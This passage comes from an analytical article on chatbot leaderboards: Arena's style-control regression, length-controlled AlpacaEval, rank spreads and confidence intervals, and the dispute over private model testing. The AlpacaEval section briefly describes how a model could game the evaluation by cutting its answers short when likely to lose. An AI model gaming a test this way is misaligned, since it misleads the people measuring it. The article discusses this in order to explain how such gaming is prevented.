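Jha calls the 9.2 percent rate a floor because unanimous pairs are probably easier. On all 10,461 pairs, the rate ranges from 2.5 to 29.8 percent, depending on how the analyst resolves split verdicts.

These reversals don't necessarily mean that experts and crowdworkers have different tastes. Suppose all four raters came from one group whose members agreed on 70 percent of decisive verdicts, and all pairs of answers were equally hard to judge. If the raters were split into two teams of two, the teams would still choose opposite answers on about 9 percent of the pairs where each team was unanimous. Jha doesn't compare the reversals with this chance rate. A direct check would be to take the pairs where each answer received two votes. If being an expert made no difference, both experts would choose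 one answer and both crowdworkers the other on a third of those pairs.

The models' win rates are better evidence that the groups differ. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, and these changes had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about one point. The rest probably reflects a real difference between the groups, although the rule for resolving split verdicts may have contributed.

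A change of two or three points can reorder close models. Jha estimates that two models whose win rates differ by less than 4.3 points have at least a 5 percent chance of changing places when the raters change. Near an even match, 4.3 points of win rate is about 30 points on Arena's scale, which is more than the gap between its first and tenth models.

The six MultiPref models kept their order partly because they were spread over 20 points of win rate. If ten models were spaced evenly over the same range, neighbors would be 2.2 points apart, and each neighboring pair would have about a 20 percent chance of swapping. The chance that at least one of the nine pairs swaps would then be 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87 percent. For twenty models, it would be nearly 100 percent.

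Jha checks this method against the real six-model ranking, which changes order 28 percent of the time when the data are resampled. The method also gives 28 percent, but only if the models are evenly spaced. Two of the actual models are only 0.8 points apart, and the method gives that pair alone a 38 percent chance of swapping. For the whole ranking with its actual spacing, it gives about 60 percent. If the disturbance were small enough to bring that down to 28 percent, the chance of a change in a ten-model ranking would be about 25 percent instead of 86 percent. For twenty models it would still be about 98 percent. The estimate for ten models is therefore very uncertain, but a long leaderboard would almost certainly change somewhere if different people voted.

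### When experts are worth their cost

The number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. If experts and crowd raters prefer the same model but experts prefer it by a larger margin, the number of crowd votes that one expert vote is worth equals the square of the ratio of the experts' margin to the crowd's.

Suppose crowdworkers prefer the better of two models 70 percent of the time and experts prefer it 80 percent of the time. Their margins over 50 percent are 0.20 and 0.30, and the square of the ratio is 2.25, so experts are the better buy if they cost less than 2.25 times as much per vote. If experts cost ten times as much, their margin would have to be more than three times the crowdworkers' margin to be the better buy.

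An evaluator can measure this ratio by having both groups judge two models known to be clearly different. If the models are nearly tied, a few hundred votes are too few to distinguish a margin of 0.05 from one of 0.10. The ratio may not be the same for subtler differences, so the result is only a rough guide.

The calculation doesn't apply if experts and crowd raters prefer different models. The evaluator then has to decide whose preference matters. For a general chatbot, it is the users' preference, and paying for experts could produce a precise measurement of the wrong group's preference. For a tool that drafts contracts, a thousand votes from people who can't recognize a dangerous clause may be less useful than fifty from lawyers. Experts are also more likely to be worth paying for when the individual verdicts will train a reward model, because the model would learn any mistake the crowd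 shares.

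## Adjusting votes for length and formatting

Voters judge an answer partly by its length and layout. This can change the order of two models that are close in quality, but it hardly matters when one is much better. If writing long answers adds 20 points to a model's Arena score, a model that would otherwise be 10 points behind moves ahead, but one that would be 200 points behind does not. On 22 November 2026, only 26 points separated the first and tenth models on Arena.

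In *chatbot arena analysis*, Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners in LMArena's release of 140,000 votes from 2025. One predictor used only the models' overall win rates. The other used eleven style features of the text, such as word count, bold type and bullet points, and nothing about its meaning. Liu measured how often each predictor ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, so 50 percent is chance. Both scored about 73 percent when the two models' win rates were far apart. When the win rates were within five percentage points, the win-rate predictor scored 53 percent and the style predictor 58.5 percent.

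Liu overstates the case in concluding that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models. Win rates were bound to predict badly in close match-ups, because Liu defined a close match-up as one with similar win rates. The style predictor was not much better than chance, and some of its success may come from quality, since the longer answer may also be more complete.

### Arena's regression

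In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* announced an adjustment called style control. GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, was ranking surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude models were ranking lower than many users expected. LMSYS suspected that length and formatting partly explained these rankings.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts a vote from the difference between two models' scores. Style control adds four terms for differences between the two answers:

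log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here β is a model's strength, and the four *z*'s are the differences in length, headers, bold type and lists. LMSYS measured length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Each γ is the weight voters give to one of the differences. LMSYS estimates the strengths and weights together from the recorded votes. The leaderboard shows only the strengths, which predict the vote when all four differences are zero.

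Each *z* starts as a relative difference:

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

LMSYS explains this choice with two pairs of answers, one with lengths of 500 and 520 tokens and the other with lengths of 20 and 40. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but the relative difference is 0.02 in the first and 0.33 in the second. LMSYS then rescales each feature so that a value of 1 is one standard deviation.

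The table shows the weights that LMSYS found. Multiplying a weight by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Arena points.

| Feature | Weight with all four included | In points | Weight with formatting only | Weight with length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 | – |

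When two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has a 56 percent chance of winning, the same advantage as a 43-point rating lead. Formatting has a much smaller effect. Most of the apparent effect of lists disappears once the analysis accounts for length, because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

The regression estimates the weight for length mainly from whether a model wins more often than usual on prompts where its answer is unusually long compared with its rival's. Each model also has its own strength in the regression, which accounts for how often it wins on average, so the weight doesn't simply reflect good models writing long answers.

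The adjustment changed many ranks in 2024. Several models could share a rank.

| Model | Original rank | Length adjusted | Formatting adjusted | Both adjusted | Hard prompts, original and both adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May version) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
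| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

Grok-2 mini fell twelve places and Claude 3 Opus rose six, while the top two models overall kept their ranks. Llama 3.1 405B ranked sixth overall both before and after the full adjustment, although LMSYS writes that it rose substantially.

### Two models that change places

Suppose model A wins 51.5 percent of its votes against model B, a lead of about 10 rating points. A's answers average 600 tokens and B's average 400, so the relative difference in length is 200/1,000, or 0.2. If the standard deviation of that difference across all votes is 0.4 (an invented figure), then *z* for length is 0.5.

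| Step | Log-odds that A wins | In points |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded votes | 0.060 | A ahead by 10 |
| Part due to length, 0.249 × 0.5 | 0.125 | 22 |
| What remains at equal length | −0.065 | B ahead by 11 |

B now leads and should win 51.6 percent of votes between answers of equal length, although voters preferred A's actual answers. (The real regression uses the difference on every vote instead of the averages, but the result is nearly the same.)

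A similar swap happened at the top of a smaller leaderboard run by Scale AI, a company that sells training data. Scale AI asks people to compare two answers in the middle of an ordinary chat. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 67 percent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer, and 20 percent when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

Before any adjustment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place, and GPT-5 Chat was among the models tied for second. Gemini wrote some of the longest answers. After adjusting for length, it fell to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose to first. After also adjusting for formatting and loading time, GPT-5 Chat was 53 points ahead.

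Scale AI ranks one model above another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap, so Gemini's lead before the adjustment and GPT-5 Chat's lead after it were both statistically clear. More votes would have made both results more precise, but wouldn't have helped decide which order to publish.

### The default view and later additions

Style control began as an option, but *RSI Arena* (2026), which applies the same method to its own votes, reports that it has been Arena's default view since May 2025. A five-point lead on the main text leaderboard is therefore a lead after adjusting for length and formatting. Arena also publishes versions of its text, image, search and document leaderboards without style control.

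Without the adjustment, how far today's top ten models would move depends on how much their usual answer lengths differ, and small differences would be enough to change the order. With the 2024 weight and the spread assumed in the example, answers 14 percent longer add 7 points to a model's score, the gap between first and second on 22 November. Answers 12 percent longer add 6 points, enough to reorder the models from fifth to tenth. A model would need answers about 63 percent longer to gain the 26 points between tenth and first.

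The 2024 weight is probably still a reasonable guide. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues found a weight of 0.238 for length (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*), and LMArena reported that the weights stayed fairly stable into that summer.

The April analysis added the number of emojis and the answer's tone, which a Gemini model sorted into five grades. Voters tended to prefer cheerful answers. The weights were 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one, so tone mattered about as much as headers and far less than length. Very negative answers, however, beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. Emojis had almost no effect. With tone and emojis included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

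The experimental Maverick shows why leaderboard operators might want such adjustments. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized to appeal to human raters. Arena then added the publicly released version separately.

Arena has since used the same technique for effects unrelated to style. When it began counting votes from converted single-model chats in May 2026, it found that voters favored the answer on the left and that models did better if the earlier part of the chat came from a model by the same company. The regression now includes a separate term for each effect. For search assistants, Arena went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in August 2025, because style affected those votes differently and it wanted to study the difference first.

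### Length control for machine judges

AlpacaEval is an automated test in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is its win rate, which developers could raise by making the model wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

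Their regression has three parts:

log-odds that the model beats the baseline = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

The tanh function flattens out, so each extra sentence counts for less as the difference in length grows. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all 805 instructions. The result is still a win rate, and the baseline still scores 50 percent against itself.

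Arena uses one length weight for all models, but Dubois and colleagues give each model its own weight, φ. A developer could exploit this by making a model cut its answer short whenever it was likely to lose, because the regression would then attribute those losses to length rather than to the model. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first.

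To test whether the adjustment prevented gaming, they told models to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible.

| Model | Original win rate: concise / normal / detailed | Length-controlled win rate: concise / normal / detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 15.8 / 23.2 | 21.6 / 30.2 / 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |
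| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |

Asking GPT-4 Turbo for detail raised its win rate by 14 points before the adjustment and by less than 2 after it. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail still raised its win rate by 5 points after the adjustment, so the adjustment reduces gaming but doesn't eliminate it.

Length control also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement is not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). Arena's own ranking was not adjusted for length at the time, so the improvement doesn't show that people are indifferent to length. More likely, long answers had raised models' scores with the machine judge more than they could have with human voters. The openly available models trained with RLHF lost the most places, which fits this explanation.

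Matching Arena is also different from measuring quality. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that machine judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behave.

### When a longer answer is a better answer

The main objection to style control is that an answer may be longer because it contains more information. LMSYS concedes this in its announcement and gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better.

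The regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content that makes an answer longer or shorter. Suppose model A often adds a useful example, and readers prefer its answers for that reason. A's longer answers will win more often than its shorter ones, which raises the weight for length, and the adjustment then takes points away from A for including the examples. Refusals could have a similar effect because they are short and usually lose. This also raises the weight for length, so a model that often refuses will get back some of the points it lost.

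If style control mainly removed bias, adjusted rankings might agree better with tests that have right answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) tested this using about 127,000 decisive votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government. It compared three rankings calculated from these votes with seven capability benchmarks. For the broadest benchmark, which covered 38 of the models, the rank correlation was 0.717 without adjustment, 0.703 with formatting adjusted, and 0.635 with length and language adjusted too.

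Adjusting votes for formatting lowered their correlation with all seven benchmarks, though every difference was small enough to be chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that style control reveals which models are more capable. Several benchmarks covered fewer than 20 of the models, and a clear, friendly answer can be better for a reader in ways that a science test doesn't measure.

A proper test would show voters the same content with different formatting, chosen at random. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such tests, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues said one was still needed. In the meantime, they recommend publishing both rankings, which Arena does.

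### How the choice of features changes the result

Zilinskas and colleagues also show how much a feature's apparent effect depends on which other features are in the regression. The table gives the increase in an answer's odds of winning when it has one standard deviation more of a given feature than the other answer.

| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
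|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |

The estimated effect of bold type is 42, 30 or 18 Arena points, depending on the column. The last column uses about 10,000 fewer votes, but this explains little of the drop. None of these estimates is the true effect, because answers with more bold type usually differ in other ways.

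The full adjustment also changed the rankings, moving 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. It lowered Mistral Large by 33 places, and adjusting only for formatting lowered it from 3rd to 24th. The live Compar:IA site's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th in July 2026. Zilinskas and colleagues' formatting adjustment raised GPT-5.3 only from 45th to 27th, on an earlier and smaller set of votes. The votes don't confirm that GPT-5.3 is the best model, though the live result looks more plausible to anyone who already thinks so.

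Features outside the regression can still affect the scores. In the French votes, answers with more varied vocabulary had 16.8 percent higher odds of winning per standard deviation, equivalent to about 27 points. This effect was larger than that of length in the same regression, but Arena's 2024 method doesn't include vocabulary variety. It is hard to say whether varied vocabulary is a matter of style, since an answer with more specific information will naturally use a wider range of words.

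Scale AI adjusts for the time an answer takes to load. Its users preferred slower answers, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thinking. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh. But a model that thinks for longer may give better answers, so this adjustment can also hide real differences in quality.

Style may also matter more in some comparisons than in others, but Arena's method gives each feature a single weight. On Compar:IA, each standard deviation increase in bold type raised the odds of winning by 30.1 percent after a single question and by 7.4 percent after a longer conversation. In Liu's analysis, the weight for word count was 76 percent lower in close match-ups than in uneven ones. If length really matters less between close models, Arena's average weight overcorrects for it in those comparisons.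 But Liu didn't include a separate strength for each model, so some of the difference is probably due to better models writing longer answers in the uneven match-ups.

### The extra votes that an adjustment needs

Adjusting for length also adds uncertainty, because the weight for length is itself an estimate. In a direct comparison of two near-tied models, adjusting for one feature multiplies the number of votes needed by about

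1 + (*d*/*s*)²

where *d* is the average relative difference in length and *s* is how much that difference varies from prompt to prompt, as a standard deviation. In the example of models A and B, *d* is 0.2. The table shows the votes needed to detect a 25-point gap at equal length.

| How much the length difference varies (*s*) | Multiplier | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 2,500 |
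| 0.2 | 2 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10,000 |
| 0 | – | No number is enough |

To estimate how people would vote if both answers were the same length, the regression needs some prompts on which A's answer is not much longer than B's. If A's answers were always exactly 50 percent longer, the votes couldn't show whether people preferred A or just preferred longer answers.

Arena largely avoids this problem because it estimates the weight from votes on hundreds of models. But it then has to assume that length affects votes between A and B as much as it does on average.

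A smaller arena can't estimate the weight as precisely. *RSI Arena* found a length weight of 0.169 in its first stage (95 percent interval −0.036 to 0.370) and 0.394 in its second (0.242 to 0.559). If these weights applied to models A and B, the first would put B ahead by 4 points at equal length, with an interval from a 13-point lead for A to a 22-point lead for B. The second would put B ahead by 24 points. The ordinary sampling error in A's win rate would add further uncertainty to both estimates.

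### Using both rankings for a close pair

If the same model leads with and without style control, and both leads are larger than their uncertainty, the features in the regression don't explain its lead, but unmeasured features such as tone or vocabulary still could explain it.

If the adjustment changes the order of the models, the votes alone can't settle which one is better. Someone offering a chatbot to the public without modifying it should probably give more weight to the unadjusted ranking, since users will see the long answers and may like them. The adjusted ranking is more relevant to someone who plans to limit the length of answers, or who worries that a developer has padded them to win votes.

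The adjusted score is only a prediction of how a model will do at another length. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its length-controlled win rate fell from 50 to 41.9 percent. Shortening its answers seems to have lowered its win rate in a way that the adjustment didn't account for. An evaluator who needs answers of about 200 words can avoid this problem by asking both models for that length, checking that they comply, and collecting votes on those answers.

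## Reading a leaderboard whose top models are close

Most people choosing a chatbot look at a public leaderboard rather than collect their own votes. The top models on Arena's leaderboard are now so close that the first should beat the tenth only about 54 times in 100. With gaps that small, a model can move several places because of chance, because a rival released something new, or because its developer tested many versions and kept the one that happened to score highest.

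### How the top of Arena narrowed

News coverage of the gap between top models usually repeats figures from the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University. According to its chapter *Technical Performance* (Stanford HAI, 2025), the top model's lead over the tenth fell from 11.9 percent to 5.4 percent in about a year, and its lead over the second fell from 4.9 percent to 0.7 percent.

The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption* reports that the best American model in the 2025 edition scored 1,385, so a 5.4 percent lead over the tenth model is about 71 points. The 11.9 percent lead is roughly 130 to 140 points if the top score was then between 1,200 and 1,300. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings, has the latest figures.

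| Date | First over second | First over tenth | Expected win rate, first against tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | about 60 points | about 130–140 points | 68–69% |
| Early 2025 | about 10 | about 71 | 60% |
| Early September 2026 | 2 | 15 at most | 52% |
| 18 November 2026 | 4 | 29 | 54% |
| 29 November 2026 | 7 | 26 | 54% |

Of these dates, the top scores were closest together in early September, when IT之家 listed all ten leading models at 1,492 points or more. The scores have spread out a little since then, mainly because Google's Gemini 4 models entered above the rest. Claude Fable 5 led in September with 1,507 points and was sixth at the end of November with 1,504.

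The next edition of the AI Index instead measures the narrowing by the gap between the first and fourth models. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that this gap fell from about 97 points in the previous edition to fewer than 25 in March 2026. The four must be the best models from four different companies, because in the 2025 edition even the first and tenth models were only about 71 points apart.

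Some of that narrowing may come from a change of method. The 2026 edition uses scores with style control, which Arena made its default only after the 2025 edition came out. For February 2025, the best American model leads the best Chinese one by 23 points in the 2025 edition and by 5 points in the 2026 edition.

Here are the best scores of the eight companies that the 2026 edition follows, beside their best scores on Arena in November.

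| Company | March 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,494 | 1,526 |
| Meta | 1,335 | 1,511 |
| Anthropic | 1,503 | 1,507 |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 1,485 |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 1,484 |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 1,475 |
| xAI (now listed as SpaceXAI) | 1,495 | 1,475 |
| Mistral | 1,416 | 1,426 |

The range across all eight shrank from 168 points to 100, mostly because Meta went from last to second. But the leading four companies moved apart. They spanned 22 points in March and 39 in November, when the fourth was Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi. (xAI's lower score doesn't mean that an existing model got worse. Arena may have removed the model or revised its score as votes came in.)

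### Why percentages of a score mean nothing

In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one had 1,464, a 39-point lead that the AI Index describes as 2.7 percent. A year earlier, Scientific American also compared scores by percentage, reporting that the top model's lead over the tenth had shrunk from about 12 percent to 5 percent.

The percentage is calculated correctly but doesn't measure anything, because only the differences between Arena scores are meaningful. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every score, the same lead would become 8.4 percent. Scores have also shifted in practice. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1,201 in December 2023 and 1,288 in November 2026. The model is the same, so Arena presumably changed how it calculates scores.

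Percentages also exaggerate the narrowing, because top scores have risen. A 70-point lead is 5.8 percent of 1,200 but 4.7 percent of 1,500.

The win rate avoids these problems. A 39-point gap corresponds to a predicted win rate of 55.6 percent for the American model, counting ties as half-wins, whatever the two scores are. Calling the model "2.7 percent better" makes its lead sound negligible, but a company with millions of users might care about a modest difference of 56 wins to 44.

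### Only the top is crowded

Chatbots in general still vary widely in quality, even though the top ten score close together. On 18 November, scores on Arena's full text leaderboard ranged from 1,526 points down to 953. The top model should beat the bottom one 96 percent of the time.

The top ten models are also not all independent of one another. At the end of November, Anthropic's models held fifth to tenth place, all within 6 points of each other. Arena also lists some models more than once, at different settings for how much they think before answering. On Arena's page for 22 November, Claude Opus 4.6 was seventh at its high setting and thirteenth without it.

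Google, Meta and Anthropic together held the first 19 places on 18 November. If each company could enter only its best model, SpaceXAI would be tenth, and the gap between first and tenth place would be 51 points instead of 29. The leader's expected win rate against the tenth model would be 57 percent. So the more versions each company lists, the closer first and tenth place will look, even if no company has caught up with another.

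The top models differ more at other kinds of work. On Arena's web development leaderboard, first and tenth place were 77 points apart at the end of November, which predicts a 61 percent win rate for the leader. That leader was Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked eighth for text. It also led Arena's agent ranking, which scores models by net improvement instead of points. It scored 27.4 percent and the second-place model scored 19.1 percent, with uncertainties of 3 and 2 percentage points respectively.

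Arena's way of counting ties also brings the top models' scores slightly closer together. In the version of the text leaderboard that excludes ties, first and tenth place were 36 points apart on 18 November.

### How Arena calculates a rank spread

Arena calculates a model's rank spread, the range of places it could hold, from the confidence intervals:

- The best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval.
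- The worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval.

A model's best rank is the one it would have if its true score were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom. Its worst rank is the one it would have in the reverse case. The rule gives these results for the top four at the end of November.

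| Model | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 ± 10 | 1,517–1,537 | 1–4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 ± 5 | 1,515–1,525 | 1–4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 ± 8 | 1,504–1,520 | 1–10 |
| Muse Wonder | 1,512 ± 6 | 1,506–1,518 | 1–8 |

Take Gemini 4 Carbon. No model's interval starts above 1,537, so its best rank is first. Three other models have intervals that reach above 1,517, so its worst rank is fourth. Gemini 4 Neon could also be first, because no interval starts above 1,520. But nine other models reach above 1,504, so it could be tenth. (The published scores are rounded, which could change some of these ranks by one place.)

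A model's rank can reveal little about the model itself, since it can change while the model's score stays the same. In mid-November, IT之家 listed Meta's Muse Wonder third with 1,511 points. A week later it listed the model fourth with the same score, because Gemini 4 Neon had entered with 1,513.

Ranks are even less stable a little lower down, where more models share each score. On 18 November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 24th with 1,485 ± 10 points, and its rank spread ran from 9th to 50th. Over the next eleven days it dropped to 29th and climbed back to 27th, while its score went from 1,485 to 1,482 and then 1,483. IT之家 singled out the climb, a gain of one point, as the clearest rise of the week among Chinese models in the main ranking.

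In small rankings, a model's rank spread can cover most of the models a reader has heard of. An Arena ranking from December 2025, with about 52,000 total votes, listed a Baidu model first based on 179 votes. Its score was 1,503 ± 47, and its rank spread was 1 to 38.

### Overlapping intervals can hide a real difference

The difference between two models' scores can be statistically significant even if their intervals overlap, so many readers are too cautious when they treat any overlap as a tie. Suppose model A scores 1,510 ± 5 and model B scores 1,502 ± 5. A's interval runs from 1,505 to 1,515 and B's from 1,497 to 1,507, so they overlap by 2 points, but the 8-point difference is still statistically significant.

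For the intervals to separate, the gap would have to exceed 5 + 5 = 10 points. That would be the right requirement if A's score were as much too high as its interval allows and B's as much too low, both at once. Independent errors rarely line up like that, so the uncertainty of the difference is smaller than the sum:

uncertainty of the difference = √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1

The difference is therefore 8 ± 7.1 points, or about 1 to 15, which excludes zero. The *p*-value is about 0.03. Treating two models as different only when their equally wide intervals don't overlap means using a significance threshold of about 0.006 instead of the usual 0.05.

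The same thing happened on the real leaderboard. On 18 November, Gemini 4 Argon had 1,522 ± 5 points and Muse Wonder had 1,511 ± 6. Their intervals just touched at 1,517, and Arena gave them rank spreads of 1–3 and 1–8. But the gap was 11 ± 7.8 points, so Argon's lead was clear by the usual standard.

Arena's definition of a tie is even looser. It treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can happen even when their intervals don't. Argon's spread was 1–3 and fourth-placed Claude Opus 5.5's was 3–10, so both include third place. But Argon's interval started at 1,517, and Opus 5.5's ended at 1,513. A gap of 15 points with an uncertainty of 7.8 would arise by chance in about 2 of 10,000 comparisons of equal models. The spreads overlap because Arena calculates each one from different assumed scores. No single set of true scores within the intervals would put Opus 5.5 above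 Argon.

Some caution is still sensible because someone who scans a leaderboard for significant gaps is running many tests at once, and a stricter threshold partly corrects for that. The calculation also assumes that the errors in two scores are independent, which isn't exactly true when one regression produces both.

Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Argon, 7 points at the end of November, is still smaller than its uncertainty of 11 points. Waiting may not reduce that uncertainty much, because Arena seems to have stopped collecting votes on Carbon. In the eleven days after 18 November, Carbon's count fell from 4,273 to 4,255, while Argon gained about 8,000 votes. If Carbon gets no more votes, its interval will stay about as wide as it is now.

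### Private test versions and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Confidence intervals don't account for a developer testing several versions and publishing only the winner. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a long critique of Arena, centers on this problem. Singh, Nan and some of their coauthors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta tested 27 private model versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested 10. These counts are based on about 5,800 battles collected from the site between January and March 2025. Meta's total was 43 when Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images is included.

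Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit of such testing by simulating a developer who picks the highest score from several versions. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width was unrelated to Arena, and that this width determined the result.

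A rough calculation supports LMArena's position on the size of the effect. It extends the earlier example of a developer testing ten equally good versions to other numbers of versions and votes.

| Equally good versions tested | Best score too high by, with 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each | With 20,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 4 |
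| 27 | 22 | 13 | 5 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 6 |

The 14 points calculated for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each is close to LMArena's 11, and accounting for ties, which reduce noise, would lower the figure. A developer choosing the best of 10 equally good versions would gain 100 points by luck alone only if each version had about 30 votes.

But an 11-point gain now moves a model much further up the ranking than it used to. In early 2024, neighbors in the top ten were about 15 points apart on average, so 11 extra points would seldom have moved a model up more than one place. At the end of November 2026, they would have raised the tenth model to the third model's score.

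Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the scores are consistent with each other because their intervals overlap. That is true, since the 17-point gap is well within the uncertainty of about 30 points for two scores this noisy. But the result also supports the critics' argument, because a developer who could keep the better score would have gained four places from noise.

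They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Their intervals overlap too, but the 38-point gap is larger than the combined uncertainty of about 34 points, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring one.

When a developer picks a version that people really do prefer, its advantage is real and new votes won't remove it. Suppose a developer has 27 versions whose true scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure) and collects 3,000 votes on each. The winner will score about 24 points above the average version. Roughly 7 of those points are luck and will disappear as new votes come in. The other 17 will remain, which equals the gap between second and seventh place at the end of November.

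LMArena considers this part of the gain legitimate, because one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. Willison was disappointed with the company's first public reply, in which it stressed that it publishes only the released model's score. He thought this missed the point, because developers who can test dozens of versions and hide all but one of the results have a strong incentive to game the site.

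The 17 points are evidence that Arena's voters prefer the released version. They don't show that it is better at anything else, because the developer chose it based on those votes. A rival with equally good researchers would rank lower just because it had only one entry.

The two sides also disagree about who could test models privately. Singh and colleagues say that Arena let a few favored companies do so under an unstated policy. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer can submit as many versions as the site has room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself in 2025. It didn't adopt the critics' proposals to publish every private score and limit each company to about three versions at once. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, however, LMArena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional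 until it had 2,000 new votes after release.

### Unequal sampling and training on Arena's prompts

Singh and colleagues found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of the battles in a day, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3 percent. LMArena says that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

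The two sides' figures for how the data was divided overall are closer than their argument suggests. LMArena objects to a claim that open models received only 8.8 percent of the data and gives 40.9 percent as the true figure. But Singh and colleagues use a figure of about 8.8 percent only for fully open-source models. They count another 29.7 percent for models with public weights but less open licenses, for a total of 38.6 percent.

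More battles narrow a model's confidence interval but shouldn't raise its score directly. They also give its developer more data, which is the larger concern. A company that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to that model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may have to ask Arena for the data and can get only 20 percent of it.

Those prompts are useful partly because visitors submit some of them again. In January, 7.3 percent of the prompts that Cohere had received in December 2024 appeared again word for word. Arena removes duplicates from the data it publishes, so the repetition is hard to see there.

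To find out how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in the share of training data that came from Arena. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
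|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

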